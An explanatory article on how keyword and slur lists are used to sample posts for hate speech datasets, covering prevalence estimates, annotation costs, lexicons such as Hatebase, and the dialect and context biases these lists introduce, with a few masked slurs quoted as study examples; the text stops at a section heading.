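# Keyword sampling of toxic text: how slur lists shape annotated datasets and what they miss

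## Why toxic text is collected with keywords

Keyword sampling is a way to choose which posts to label when building a dataset of hateful or abusive language. Researchers list words, often slurs and swear words, search a platform for posts that contain any of them, and send only the matches to annotators, who mark each post as, for example, hateful, offensive or neutral. The researchers then use the labeled posts to train and test classifiers, which are programs that assign the same labels to posts nobody has read. They sample by keyword because hateful posts are a very small share of what people write online, and someone reading posts at random has to get through several hundred to find one.

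### What annotated posts are for

Almost every system for detecting online abuse learns from examples that people have labelled. In *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) review 63 public datasets of this kind. They list three uses for the systems trained on them: measuring how much abuse there is and where, finding posts that break a platform's rules, and identifying victims who need support. Researchers typically train a classifier on one part of a dataset and test it on another, so the choice of posts affects both what the classifier learns and the score it gets. Platforms have many moderated posts but rarely share them, for reasons of privacy, ethics and public relations, so academic researchers mostly have to collect and label their own.

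Labelling text by hand is slow. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues ran the largest manual labelling effort in the field so far for *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026). Their 36 annotators labelled 540,000 tweets and earned between 5 and 24 dollars an hour, depending on country, education and experience. Three annotators read each tweet independently, because people disagree. Their agreement on whether a tweet was hateful, offensive or neutral was 0.50 (Fleiss' kappa), on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

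### Hateful, offensive, explicit, implicit

Hateful text attacks people for a group identity such as race, nationality, religion, gender or sexual orientation. Offensive text is insulting or profane but doesn't attack people for such an identity, and everything else is neutral. *NAIJAHATE* (Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of Nigerian tweets, gives "My hate for northern people keeps growing" as an example of hateful text. A tweet telling someone to stop talking rubbish and calling him a fool is offensive but not hateful.

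A second distinction, between explicit and implicit wording, matters more for keyword searches. *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) separates explicit abuse, which is unambiguous and often contains a slur, from implicit abuse, which relies on sarcasm, stereotype or coded terms. One of its implicit examples, about an ethnic group the writer never names, is "most of them come north and are good at just mowing lawns". Another is "skypes", which users of online forums wrote to mean Jews.

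The Nigerian tweet about northern people is harder to classify because it is openly hateful but contains no slur or swear word. A search for slurs would miss it, just as it would miss the joke about lawns. For keyword sampling, then, it is practical to call abuse explicit if it contains a slur or other abusive word, and implicit if it contains none. *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, a 2020 survey, concludes that collecting text with known abusive words cannot give a representative set of implicit abuse.

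### How rare hateful posts are

The best estimates of how common hate speech is come from random samples of everything on a platform. For the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues drew 30,000 random tweets in each of eight languages from a single day, 21 September 2022. Of those 240,000 tweets, 706 (0.29%) were hateful, with rates ranging from 0.11% in Portuguese to 0.60% in French. Weighting the languages by volume lowers the average to 0.23%, because so many tweets are in English and only 0.19% of the English sample was hateful. Violent hate (threats and calls for physical harm) made up 0.025% of tweets.

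The earlier study by Tonneau and colleagues took about 30,000 random tweets from Nigerian Twitter users' timelines from 2007 to 2023 and found that 0.16% were hateful and 1.6% were offensive. The 2026 study found a similar rate of hate in its Nigerian sample, with 51 hateful tweets in 30,000 (0.17%). The match is reassuring because the samples cover very different periods, though Manuel Tonneau led both studies and they define hate similarly.

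Older estimates are less precise. *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) estimates that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on which label one counts.

Much of the spread comes from definitions. *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a third study from the same group, sampled the same day of Twitter but counted attacks on political groups, such as "Greens are vermin", as hateful. Its average rate across eight languages and four countries is 0.7%. The 2026 study applied Twitter's policy, which does not list political groups as protected, and its counts give a rate of 0.29% for the same languages and countries. In German, where political targets made up as much as 66% of all hate under the wider definition, the rate falls from 1.0% to 0.25%. In Kenya it is about 0.2% under both definitions.

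Counting offensive posts as well would raise the figures much further. In Tonneau and colleagues' one-day sample, offensive tweets outnumbered hateful ones by 2.5 to 1 in French and 19 to 1 in Portuguese. A prevalence figure for "abuse" or "toxicity" is therefore of very little use without a definition of the term.

### What a random sample costs

At these rates, people posted roughly 225,000 hateful tweets in the eight languages on that September day, but they are hard to find because they are such a small share of the total. If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, collecting 1,000 hateful ones means labelling about 345,000 tweets (1,000 ÷ 0.0029). With three annotators per tweet, that is just over a million judgements. If annotators instead label posts matched by a keyword list, and one in three matches is hateful, 3,000 posts are enough.

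| Where the posts come from | Share hateful | Posts to label for 1,000 hateful ones | Judgements, three per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, Portuguese | 0.11% | 909,000 | 2,730,000 |
| Random, Nigerian Twitter | 0.16% | 625,000 | 1,875,000 |
| Random, mean of eight languages | 0.29% | 345,000 | 1,034,000 |
| Random, French | 0.60% | 167,000 | 500,000 |
| Random, political groups included | 0.7% | 143,000 | 429,000 |
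| Keyword list, one match in three hateful | 33.3% | 3,000 | 9,000 |

If annotators read 100 tweets an hour, the speed Tonneau and colleagues assume for human moderators, the random sample at 0.29% takes about 10,300 hours and the keyword sample takes 90. At the 5 to 24 dollars an hour that annotators in that study received, the random sample costs roughly 52,000 to 248,000 dollars and the keyword sample 450 to 2,160. Founta and colleagues started by paying crowdworkers 5 cents for a batch of ten tweets, which would lower the cost of the random sample to about 5,200 dollars and the keyword sample to 45. At any of these rates, the random sample costs about 115 times as much as the keyword sample.

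The one-in-three figure is realistic. Besides its random sample, the Nigerian dataset includes 1,607 annotated tweets picked using hate-related words and the names of frequently attacked groups. A third of these were hateful, 17% offensive and half neutral. Annotators therefore found around 530 hateful tweets in this set, compared with about 48 among the 30,000 random tweets.

A classifier also needs enough examples of hate to learn from. Most datasets in one earlier review that Vidgen and Derczynski discuss had fewer than 10,000 entries. At a rate of 0.29%, a random sample of 10,000 tweets would contain 29 hateful ones, spread over every target group and every kind of attack. A program that labeled all 10,000 harmless would be right 99.7% of the time. This helps explain why researchers look for ways to collect more abuse than a random sample would contain. On average, 36.7% of the content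 in the 63 datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed was abusive, although they put the true rate on platforms at probably below 1%. Two of the datasets were collected without searching for abuse, and about 1% of their content was abusive.

Keyword lists help most when the target is rare, as hate speech is, and much less when it is something people talk about all the time. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria that mention gender in any way, friendly or hostile. Of their keyword matches, 66% were on topic, but so were 24% to 35% of random comments, so the list only roughly doubled the yield. On Nigerian Twitter, by contrast, tweets selected with keywords were about 200 times as likely to be hateful as random ones.

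### Precision and recall of a list

Precision and recall measure how well a keyword list works. Precision is the share of matched posts that are hateful (or abusive, if that is the target). Recall is the share of all hateful posts that the list matches.

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 posts, 29 are hateful. A keyword list matches 60 posts, and annotators find that 20 of those are hateful. The list's precision is 20 out of 60, or 33%. Its recall is 20 out of 29, or 69%, and annotators never see the other nine hateful posts.

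Precision is easier to measure than recall because the annotators read every match anyway. Calculating recall requires knowing that there were 29 hateful posts in total, which means labelling posts the list did not match. This is the expensive work the list was supposed to avoid. A research team can therefore finish a keyword dataset knowing its exact precision without knowing its recall.

A more extreme list does not guarantee better precision either. As a side check in the 2026 study, Tonneau and colleagues searched the whole day of Twitter, some 375 million tweets including retweets, for nine phrases in four languages that call outright for killing Jews, Muslims or Black people. The phrases should have been unambiguous, and the team wanted to see whether Twitter had removed the most blatant cases before the data reached them. They read the 90 tweets the search returned and judged five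 to be real violent hate, a precision of under 6%. Recall must also have been tiny, given an estimated 11,000 violent hateful tweets that day across the eight languages, though the team did not intend the nine phrases to be exhaustive.

### How common the practice is

*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets of hateful, abusive and offensive language in 36 languages. Keyword sampling was the most common way of choosing posts, used in 73 datasets (54%). In 26 datasets, researchers selected by page, collecting comments posted to a forum, Facebook page or account where they expected hate. In 25, they selected by user, collecting what particular people had posted. These counts overlap because 47 datasets combine methods. Some combinations narrow the selection by requiring a post to contain a listed word and come from a chosen page, while others widen it by accepting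 posts that meet either condition.

Seven more datasets contain posts selected using an existing model's scores. Six datasets with millions of entries are unfiltered and use the platform's own moderation decisions as labels.

Wang and colleagues' figure of 73 covers datasets collected through any keyword or hashtag search, so it includes those built from lists of topic words, such as the names of groups or events, as well as lists of slurs. The number of datasets that rely on slurs and profanity is presumably smaller. The survey also found 23 datasets whose creators report no definition of what they were labelling, which makes it hard to say what precision would mean for their lists.

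Keyword sampling is about as old as the public datasets of toxic text. Research on detecting abuse picked up in the early 2010s, when Karthik Dinakar and colleagues studied cyberbullying (2011 and 2012), Warner and Hirschberg studied hate speech (2012) and Kwok and Wang studied racist tweets (2013). Vidgen and Derczynski date the first substantial study to 2012, and all 63 public datasets in their review appeared between 2016 and 2020. One of the first came from Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy, who in 2016 gathered nearly 17,000 tweets by searching for hate-related terms and following particular users. In 2017 Jennifer Golbeck and colleagues drew keywords from blocklists and other online sources to collect 35,000 tweets, and Thomas Davidson and colleagues sampled tweets with a lexicon of hate terms. Two of the three datasets that Vidgen and Derczynski say dominate the field, Waseem and Hovy's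 and Davidson's, began with a search for such terms. Researchers still use keyword lists. *MexHat* (2026), a dataset of Mexican Spanish videos, started from 56 expressions that a government guide to inclusive language advises against and 29 terms from Hatebase, an online database of hate vocabulary. Koch and colleagues also used a list in 2026, but for each country they combined 1,500 keyword matches with 1,500 random comments and another 200 that contained no word on the list.

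## How a keyword list is built and applied

Keyword lists vary widely in length. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) report in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that Waseem and Hovy searched Twitter for 17 terms and Golbeck and colleagues for ten. The list that Koch and colleagues used for YouTube comments has 1,530 entries. Whatever the length, the steps are much the same. Researchers gather a first set of terms, remove those that bring in too much harmless text, and sometimes look for related terms to add. They then search a platform or a collection they have already downloaded. The search usually returns far more posts than they can label, so before annotation they reduce the matches at random or limit the number of posts per word. Many teams skip a step, most often removing terms from the list.

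### Where the terms come from

For about a decade the usual starting point was Hatebase, a public database of words that internet users had identified as hate speech. The Sentinel Project, a genocide-prevention group, opened it on 25 March 2013, hoping researchers could use the vocabulary to detect the early stages of a genocide. The group's *Hatebase* describes a Wikipedia-like site where people classified terms and logged "sightings" of them in particular places, with an API through which other people's programs could fetch the data. In an undated appeal for volunteers, the Sentinel Project counted more than 1,100 terms and 650,000 sightings. The database later grew to more than 3,600 terms, according to *Who determines what's hate?*, an article in the Canadian newspaper Milenio Stadium. *Addressing Hate Speech with Data Science* (Srba, Lenzini and colleagues, 2021) calls it the most popular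 lexicon for detecting hate speech.

Hatebase's owners retired it in 2022. According to Hatebase, they deleted the user data and withdrew support for the API but left the website up as a browsable archive. Anyone who takes terms from it today gets a list that has not grown since 2022.

Hatebase mostly contains slurs. For general profanity, researchers often use No Swearing, an online dictionary of swear words. In *Hidden behind the obvious*, Yin and Zubiaga (2022) combined 1,532 slurs from Hatebase with 298 swear words from No Swearing to study how these words affect datasets and classifiers. They first removed the swear words that Hatebase also lists as slurs. Academics have also compiled lexicons, some much longer. The table shows the sizes of six popular lists, as given by Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) in *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, along with Yin and Zubiaga's figure for No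 Swearing.

| List | Entries | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| HurtLex | 11,008 | Academic |
| Lexicon of Abusive Words | 1,650 | Academic |
| Hatebase | 1,565 | Internet users |
| Google Profanity Words | 958 | Public word list |
| Corpus for Harassment | 737 | Academic |
| Google Code Archive | 458 | Public word list |
| No Swearing, without words also in Hatebase | 298 | Online dictionary |

Some lexicons come with scores. The Lexicon of Abusive Words, by Michael Wiegand and colleagues, rates each word's abusiveness using a model they trained. *An NLP-Assisted Bayesian Time Series Analysis for Prevalence of Twitter Cyberbullying* (2022) used the 100 highest-scoring words to search Twitter. Two similar studies had used only about 25 words and about ten.

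Other teams take their terms from hateful text. *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction* (2018) explains that Waseem and Hovy first searched Twitter by hand for common slurs and for terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities, then noted which terms recurred in the hateful results. *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023) used a statistical method to extract the top 100 keywords from each of 21 hateful Reddit forums, and added these to keywords from an earlier study. This kind of list follows actual usage more closely than a dictionary can, but it also reflects the particular obsessions of the chosen forums' users.

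Keyword lists can include more than slurs. A team led by the political scientist Jeffrey Kopstein and the historian David Frey listed expressions tied to antisemitic tropes and conspiracy stories, then merged them with a hate speech dictionary and the Anti-Defamation League's database of white-nationalist slogans and symbols. UC Irvine's *Kopstein study maps link between explicit and implicit antisemitic content* (2025) puts the merged list at 892 explicit and 278 implicit terms. The implicit part took two subject specialists to write and covers hatred of only one group.

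### Cutting the list down

Raw lists contain many ordinary words. Hatebase includes "India", which people occasionally use as a slur but almost always use as the name of the country. Ali and colleagues therefore removed non-English words, repeated entries and generic terms from their lexicons before using them. This reduced the six lists in the table from 16,376 entries in total to 749 words.

Gao, Kuppersmith and Huang (2017) filtered their list much more heavily in *Recognizing Explicit and Implicit Hate Speech*. They pooled slurs from Hatebase, the Racial Slurs Database and a web page of LGBT slang, ranked them by how often they occurred in tweets, and removed the ambiguous and outdated ones. They kept the top 20 that they considered reliable, in singular and plural. Ranking by frequency makes sense for a short list, because a slur that nobody uses retrieves no tweets. For the Musk study,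 three annotators instead rated every keyword as never, sometimes or always hateful, which at least records their judgement.

Reading the posts a keyword retrieves is a better way to check it than judging the keyword alone. For *Peer to Peer Hate* (2018), researchers reviewed their Hatebase phrases five times and dropped any that returned tweets with other meanings or that depended heavily on context. This left 51 phrases covering eight kinds of hate. Even these matched non-hateful tweets in Twitter's public 1% stream, so the team added a classifier and further filters, and finished with 27,330 tweets. A companion dataset, described in *Hate Lingo* (2018), went through similar filters. In samples from that dataset, annotators judged 95.6% of tweets about groups and 97.8% of tweets aimed at individuals to be hateful.

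Those figures are much higher than the one match in three from the Nigerian list, though partly because of the filters. Filtering out a term raises the list's precision if that term did worse than average, but it can only lower recall or leave it unchanged.

### Adding related words

A list can also grow from its own results. Gao and colleagues treated every tweet that contained one of their 20 slurs as hateful and looked for other words typical of those tweets. Each word got a score:

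score = frequency in tweets labelled hateful ÷ frequency in the unlabelled collection

A word had to appear at least ten times in the hateful tweets and score above 100 to count as a new slur. For example, a word that makes up one in 2,000 words of the hateful tweets and one in 250,000 words overall scores 125 and joins the list. An ordinary insult that is ten times as common in the hateful tweets as overall scores 10, which is too low to qualify. The program then searched 10 million unlabelled tweets for the new slurs, added the matches to the hateful tweets and repeated the process.

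No person checks the labels inside this loop, so if a harmless word gets onto the list, it brings in harmless tweets that influence which words are added next. Gao and colleagues set the threshold high for that reason. The loop also runs out of new examples unless some come from outside its own vocabulary. With word matching alone, the system identified an estimated 52,958 hateful tweets in a test collection of 62 million. When the researchers paired it with a neural network that judged whole tweets and could supply hateful ones containing no known slur, the estimate rose to 214,997.

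Ali and colleagues used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers computed from the words that usually appear around it, so words used in similar contexts get similar numbers. The team compared the words in their posts with their 749 toxic words and flagged any whose cosine similarity to a toxic word was at least 0.75, having also tried 0.7 and 0.8. They then read every flagged word and rejected 36% as non-toxic or irrelevant. If an ordinary word such as "India" had stayed on the starting list, the method would have proposed the names of other countries.

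Both techniques look for words that are used like the ones already listed. They are good at finding new spellings of old slurs, and new slurs used by people who also use the old ones. They could easily miss a group that has its own vocabulary and whose posts share little with the starting list.

### From search to labels in Davidson's dataset

*Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the full procedure. The researchers started with the Hatebase lexicon and used Twitter's API to search for tweets containing any of its terms. The results came from 33,458 users. The researchers then downloaded those users' timelines, which gave them 85.4 million tweets, or about 2,550 per user. From these, they drew a random sample of roughly 25,000 tweets that contained a Hatebase term.

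The list therefore filtered the data twice, first to select people and then to select from their tweets. The dataset could include only people who had used a listed word in a tweet that the search returned.

Crowdworkers labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, or neither. At least three people read each one, and the majority decided its label. The instructions told them to consider context and warned that a word, however offensive, didn't necessarily make a tweet hateful. After the researchers set aside tweets without a majority, 24,802 remained.

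| Label | Majority of annotators | All annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 5% | 1.3% |
| Offensive | 76% | 53% |
| Neither | 16.6% | 11.8% |

Yin and Zubiaga count 1,430 hateful tweets among the 24,783 in the released version. Crowdworkers made about 75,000 judgements to find them. The label was unanimous for only about a quarter of the tweets that a majority called hateful, compared with about 70% of those called offensive.

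Davidson and colleagues take the 5% as evidence that Hatebase is imprecise. They also point out that the low figure is partly due to their stricter definition; an earlier Twitter study with a looser one had flagged 11.6% of its tweets. Even so, the list seems to have made hateful tweets around 20 times easier to find. Tonneau and colleagues found a rate of 0.29% in random tweets from eight languages, and at that rate a random sample of 25,000 would have contained about 72 hateful tweets. The comparison is rough because the years and definitions differ.

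In a footnote, Davidson and colleagues advise anyone who must use a lexicon to prefer a small, precise one to a large one with higher recall, and they published a shortened version of Hatebase. This is sound advice for a team that pays by the label, and the *Hate Lingo* figures give an idea of how far precision can rise with a strict list and good filters. But a shorter list leaves more hateful posts unmatched. Davidson and colleagues also urge researchers to look for hateful text that doesn't depend on particular keywords, which is better advice but harder to follow.

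Researchers have continued to use the original method. For *Investigating Annotator Bias in Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection* (2024), Das, Zhang and colleagues searched Twitter for terms from the Hatebase lexicon and collected 3,003 tweets. Three graduate students in speech-language pathology labelled them, with a similar instruction to consider more than the individual words.

### Why common words fill the dataset

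Hatebase offered Davidson and colleagues well over a thousand terms, but these did not contribute equally. When researchers pool all matching posts and draw from the pool at random, every post has the same chance of selection. A word that occurs in many posts therefore gets many places. If few posts contain two listed words, then

a word's share of the dataset = posts containing that word ÷ posts containing any listed word

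The abusiveness of a word doesn't enter into the calculation. Nor does the effort that went into choosing it.

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber counted slurs in 14.5 million tweets from people whose language resembles that of mostly white areas of the United States. About 0.5% of the tweets contained "b\*tch" and about 0.15% contained "n\*gga". The "-er" spelling of the second word, which the 2017 study found to be generally associated with hate speech, occurred in 555 tweets (0.004%). Suppose a list consists of these three words and the budget allows 1,000 posts. The table compares a random draw from all the matches with a draw capped at 300 posts per word.

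| Term | Tweets containing it | Random draw of 1,000 | Share | Cap of 300 per word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "b\*tch" | 72,500 | 765 | 76.5% | 300 | 33.3% |
| "n\*gga" | 21,750 | 229 | 22.9% | 300 | 33.3% |
| "-er" spelling | 555 | 6 | 0.6% | 300 | 33.3% |
| Total | 94,805 | 1,000 | 100% | 900 | 100% |

Annotators see the most hateful of the three words six times in the random draw and 300 times in the capped sample, which also has fewer posts to read.

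The cap also changes how many hateful posts the sample contains. Suppose 2% of posts with the first word are hateful, 3% with the second and 50% with the third. The random draw then contains about 25 hateful posts (15 + 7 + 3), a precision of 2.5%. The capped sample contains 165 (6 + 9 + 150), or 18.3%. The list is the same in both cases, so a keyword list's precision is hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers sampled the matches.

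In exchange, the capped sample no longer shows how people on the platform use these words. A third of it contains a slur that accounts for fewer than one match in a hundred. Researchers who kept the match counts for each word can correct for this. Each sampled post with the first word represents about 242 posts on the platform (72,500 ÷ 300), each with the second about 73, and each with the third fewer than two. Weighting the labels by these numbers brings the share of hateful posts back to 2.5%.

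A common slur can also appear in more posts than its cap allows, because the cap limits only the posts researchers draw for that word. A post drawn for a rare slur may contain the common one too.

The matches depend as much on who wrote the posts as on the list. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber made the same count in 1.1 million tweets from people whose language resembles that of mostly Black areas, and found "n\*gga" in 2.25% of tweets and "b\*tch" in 1.7%. A random draw of 1,000 matches from that collection would contain about 569 posts with the first word, 430 with the second and one with the "-er" spelling.

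Profanity is just as concentrated in a few words. In *Cursing in English on Twitter*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2014) examined 51 million tweets by 14 million users. Gizmodo Australia reported that one word made up 34.73% of the cursing and seven words made up more than 90%. A search with all 298 words from No Swearing would probably return mostly posts containing the same few words.

This largely explains the 5% in Davidson and colleagues' dataset. They sampled their keyword matches at random, which favoured common terms. Yin and Zubiaga found that gender slurs are even more frequent in the dataset than general profanity, whereas in two other datasets they examined, general profanity is far more frequent than any kind of slur. Davidson and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers tended to regard racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive. Sampling frequent words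 that annotators seldom call hateful produces a dataset labelled mostly as offensive.

### Other ways to thin out the matches

Some methods of reducing the number of matches preserve the mix of words. For the Musk study, researchers picked five random five-minute windows in each day of 2022 and requested every tweet from those windows that matched their list. The windows cover 1.7% of the day, and on average each word keeps its share of the matches. This suited their question of whether hate speech had become more common over time. They also collected tweets containing the word "thing" from the same windows, to check that a rise in hate speech wasn't just a rise in tweeting.

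Researchers can also balance groups of keywords. *Factoring Hate Speech* (2023), a study of hatred of Jews, used one list of slurs and one of neutral keywords. The slur list contained all 28 English Hatebase terms about Jews with at least one recorded sighting. For each date, the researchers collected similar numbers of tweets with each list. This prevented tweets found with neutral keywords from vastly outnumbering those found with slurs, but within each list, frequent terms still supplied more tweets than rare ones.

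### Spellings, new words and other languages

Keyword search matches characters, so it finds only the spellings on the list. Gao and colleagues, for example, had to enter plurals separately. To get past moderation, people misspell slurs, put punctuation between the letters or substitute a harmless word that looks similar, such as "ducking". Each variant needs its own entry or a looser search, which will also match innocent words that contain the same letters.

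New words are a worse problem, because nobody can list a slur before having heard of it. A keyword search could not use a code word such as "skypes" until someone outside the forums where it circulated understood it. Old entries also become less useful. Gao and colleagues dropped "gypsy" because people now often use it for a bohemian lifestyle. Words therefore have to be both added and removed, and Srba and colleagues name this upkeep as a basic limit of lexicons, especially when a team has to maintain them for several languages and cultures. Hatebase used to spread that work over many volunteers, but nobody has done it there since 2022.

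Hatebase had fewer terms to maintain in languages other than English. When the Sentinel Project appealed for native speakers of 25 languages, among them Arabic, Hindi, Swahili and French, Hatebase covered 90 languages, but over 60% of its roughly 1,100 terms were English and about 8% were Spanish. The other 88 languages shared some 350 terms, an average of about four each. The project attributed the imbalance to convenience, since its staff worked in English. Hatebase's *The Platform* advertises a later total of more than 95 languages, but a researcher who picked one of them might still have found only a few words.

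*From Languages to Geographies* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of hate speech datasets in eight languages, confirms the bias towards English and finds that it has steadily decreased in recent years. Someone still has to write the keyword lists, and translating an English one isn't enough, since slang and slurs differ between countries even when the language is the same.

### How a list was made for GENDIS

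*GENDIS*, a dataset of comments about gender that Koch and colleagues published in October 2026, shows how researchers now try to deal with this. Its keyword list covers a range of gender vocabulary, including pronouns, family roles, supportive phrases and slurs, but the method would also work for a slur list.

The researchers took seed terms from earlier datasets on sexism and misogyny. In November 2025 they gave the seeds to Grok 4, a large language model from xAI, and asked for 100 more candidates for each country across different categories. The prompt requested terms in both Latin letters and the local script. People in India write Hindi in both, so a list with only one form would miss text written in the other. Follow-up prompts dealt with single languages and varieties, such as Sheng, a slang of Kenyan cities that mixes Swahili and English. The prompt asked about gender-based violence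 and gendered hate speech, a narrower scope than the project's, though the seeds included friendly terms.

One of the researchers then removed duplicates, irrelevant words and variants unrelated to gender. Three reviewers for each country judged whether people there used each remaining term and whether it was ambiguous. They also corrected translations and language labels and proposed missing words. The final lists had 1,530 entries, but only 776 of them appeared in the 1.7 billion comments the team had collected.

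| Country | Entries | Found in comments | Share found | Comments searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 778 | 498 | 64% | about 1.6 billion |
| Kenya | 366 | 137 | 37% | 85 million |
| Nigeria | 386 | 141 | 37% | 80 million |
| All three | 1,530 | 776 | 51% | about 1.7 billion |

The Indian collection is about 20 times as large as the other two, which gave rare terms more chances to appear and may account for much of the difference. Still, nearly two thirds of a list that three local reviewers had approved never appeared in 80 million comments, which is a lot of text. Some of the missing terms may be used in speech or on other platforms. Others may be plausible words that a language model generated and a reviewer recognised, but that people rarely type, or rarely type in that spelling. Entries that never match do little harm, because searching for them takes no extra effort, but they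 make the length of a list a poor guide to how much it covers.

For each listed word that occurred, the researchers drew 20 comments, or all of them if there were fewer. They pooled these, removed duplicates and recorded every listed term each comment contained. The cap matters more for this list than for a list of slurs, because common words like "she" and "him" would otherwise have dominated the pool. In Kenya, 137 words with up to 20 comments each give a pool of at most 2,740, from which the team needed 1,500, so the comments drawn for any one word could fill at most 1.3% of the places. The team added random and keyword-free comments for comparison. Three annotators from the country concerned then read each comment without seeing the video or the surrounding conversation.

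## Harmless uses that the list brings in

A keyword match shows only that a post contains a certain word. Whether the post is abusive depends on what the writer meant, whom they were addressing and why, and a search can't check any of this. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives two examples from HateCheck, a public set of test sentences for hate speech detectors. A search for the slur "queer" returns both the attack "That's only natural for a queer like you" and the harmless "We fought hard for queer rights".

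Harmless matches are common. Yin and Zubiaga counted the tweets in three datasets that contain a Hatebase slur or a swear word but that annotators labelled neither abusive nor offensive. These made up 3,992 of the 24,563 matching tweets in Davidson's 2017 dataset (16%), 5,517 of 31,945 in Founta's (17%) and 583 of 2,054 in AbuseEval (28%). AbuseEval's tweets came from searches for phrases such as "you are" and "gun control". The true shares are probably higher, because annotators often label friendly swearing as offensive.

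Jana Kurrek and colleagues' Slur-Corpus has a larger share of non-derogatory uses. Each of its 40,000 Reddit comments contains a slur, but annotators labelled only 51% of them derogatory, according to *Enriching Abusive Language Detection with Community Context* (2022). This even split is partly because Kurrek's team deliberately included supportive forums as well as antagonistic ones.

### Ordinary words and second meanings

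Hatebase lists "bird", "charlie", "yankees" and "India". Davidson and colleagues found that some of the tweets their classifier rated most likely to be harmless were in the dataset only because they contained words like "charlie" and "bird". Such matches waste annotators' time but do little other damage, because annotators can easily see that they are harmless and researchers can remove the word from the list.

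A real slur that also has a harmless meaning is harder to deal with, because dropping it from the list also loses the abusive posts. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of targeted groups to judge posts containing one of three slurs, and compared their answers with scores from Perspective API, Google's widely used toxicity scorer. In British English, "f\*g" means a cigarette, and for a post about smoking 20 at once, the Perspective score for an attack on identity was 0.70 higher than the share of annotators who would report the post as hate speech. Other posts used "b\*tch" for a dog, and one annotator noted that it can also be a verb meaning to complain.

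### Reclaimed slurs and friendly swearing

People sometimes reclaim a slur aimed at their own group and use it among themselves with pride or affection. The n-word is the best-known example. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber describe the "-a" spelling as typically innocuous when African Americans use it, although many white people use it too. One of HateCheck's harmless sentences applies the word to the writer's friends and calls them the closest thing to family. A keyword search can separate the "-a" spelling from the "-er" spelling, but it can't identify who is writing.

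Swearing can be friendly without a slur, as in the compliment "That's a great fucking idea". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) gives examples from African American English, a dialect that many but not all Black Americans speak, as do some other people. Its speakers understand "I saw his ass yesterday" as a harmless way to say "I saw him yesterday", but Perspective rated the first version 95% toxic and the second 6%.

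### Lyrics, quotations and counter-speech

Davidson and colleagues found that several phrases recurring in their tweets, such as "these h\*es ain't loyal", were rap lyrics. Annotators who don't know the song may take the words as the writer's own. Paraphrased lyrics are even harder to recognise. One post in the collection by Chance and colleagues reworked lines from "Self", a song by the rapper Noname, and an exact search for the lyrics would have missed it.

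People also repeat slurs to condemn them. One tweet in Davidson's dataset read "Why no boycott of racist 'redskins'?", a reference to the former name of Washington's American football team. Crowdworkers labelled it hateful, and the researchers think this was probably because they skimmed it and picked out the slur. In an example from Chance and colleagues, the writer mocks neo-Nazis by imitating them, with four slurs in a row, and then tells them how messed up they are. Victims of abuse may also share an insult they have received.

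Counter-speech can itself be abusive. Davidson and colleagues quote a tweet in which one user attacks another's racism with a homophobic slur. An annotator could reasonably label that tweet hateful.

### How annotators treat the word

To label these posts correctly, annotators must consider how the word is used, and many don't. Founta's crowdworkers, who started with very brief definitions, labelled a tweet hateful although it used the n-word in a friendly way. Davidson's crowdworkers consistently labelled similar tweets offensive, even though they had been told not to judge by the word alone.

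Yin and Zubiaga attribute this difference to the instructions. They also cite a chi-squared test, which measures how strongly a tweet's label depends on whether it contains a keyword and gives 619 for Davidson's dataset and 57,343 for Founta's. The test is weak evidence about the instructions because chi-squared grows with the size of a dataset, and Founta's is four times as large. Only 220 of Davidson's tweets contain no keyword, so there are few to compare the others with. Among tweets with a keyword, the two groups of annotators found nearly the same share harmless (16% and 17%). The instructions may have led annotators to label friendly uses "offensive" instead of "hateful". That is an improvement, but people who use the words this way would still call the label wrong.

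The annotators' backgrounds matter too. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. People who don't speak the dialect are over-represented on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where researchers hire crowdworkers, according to *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021).

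### Whose posts fill the sample

A keyword list selects more posts from people who use its words more often, whatever they mean by them. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber counted slurs in 15.6 million tweets. Of these tweets, 7% are black-aligned, meaning they come from people whose language resembles that of mostly Black areas, and the rest are white-aligned. But at the rates the researchers report, black-aligned tweets make up 53% of the tweets containing "n\*gga" and 21% of those containing "b\*tch". In a random sample of all matches for the two words, about 32% of the tweets would be black-aligned, four and a half times their share of the collection.

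These figures may be somewhat too high. The model that sorted the tweets relies on differences in word use between areas, so using "n\*gga" could itself help lead the model to classify a person's language as black-aligned. Still, the researchers say African American English is over-represented in the 2017 dataset because some of the listed terms that were most frequent on Twitter are common in the dialect.

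### Racial disparities in five datasets

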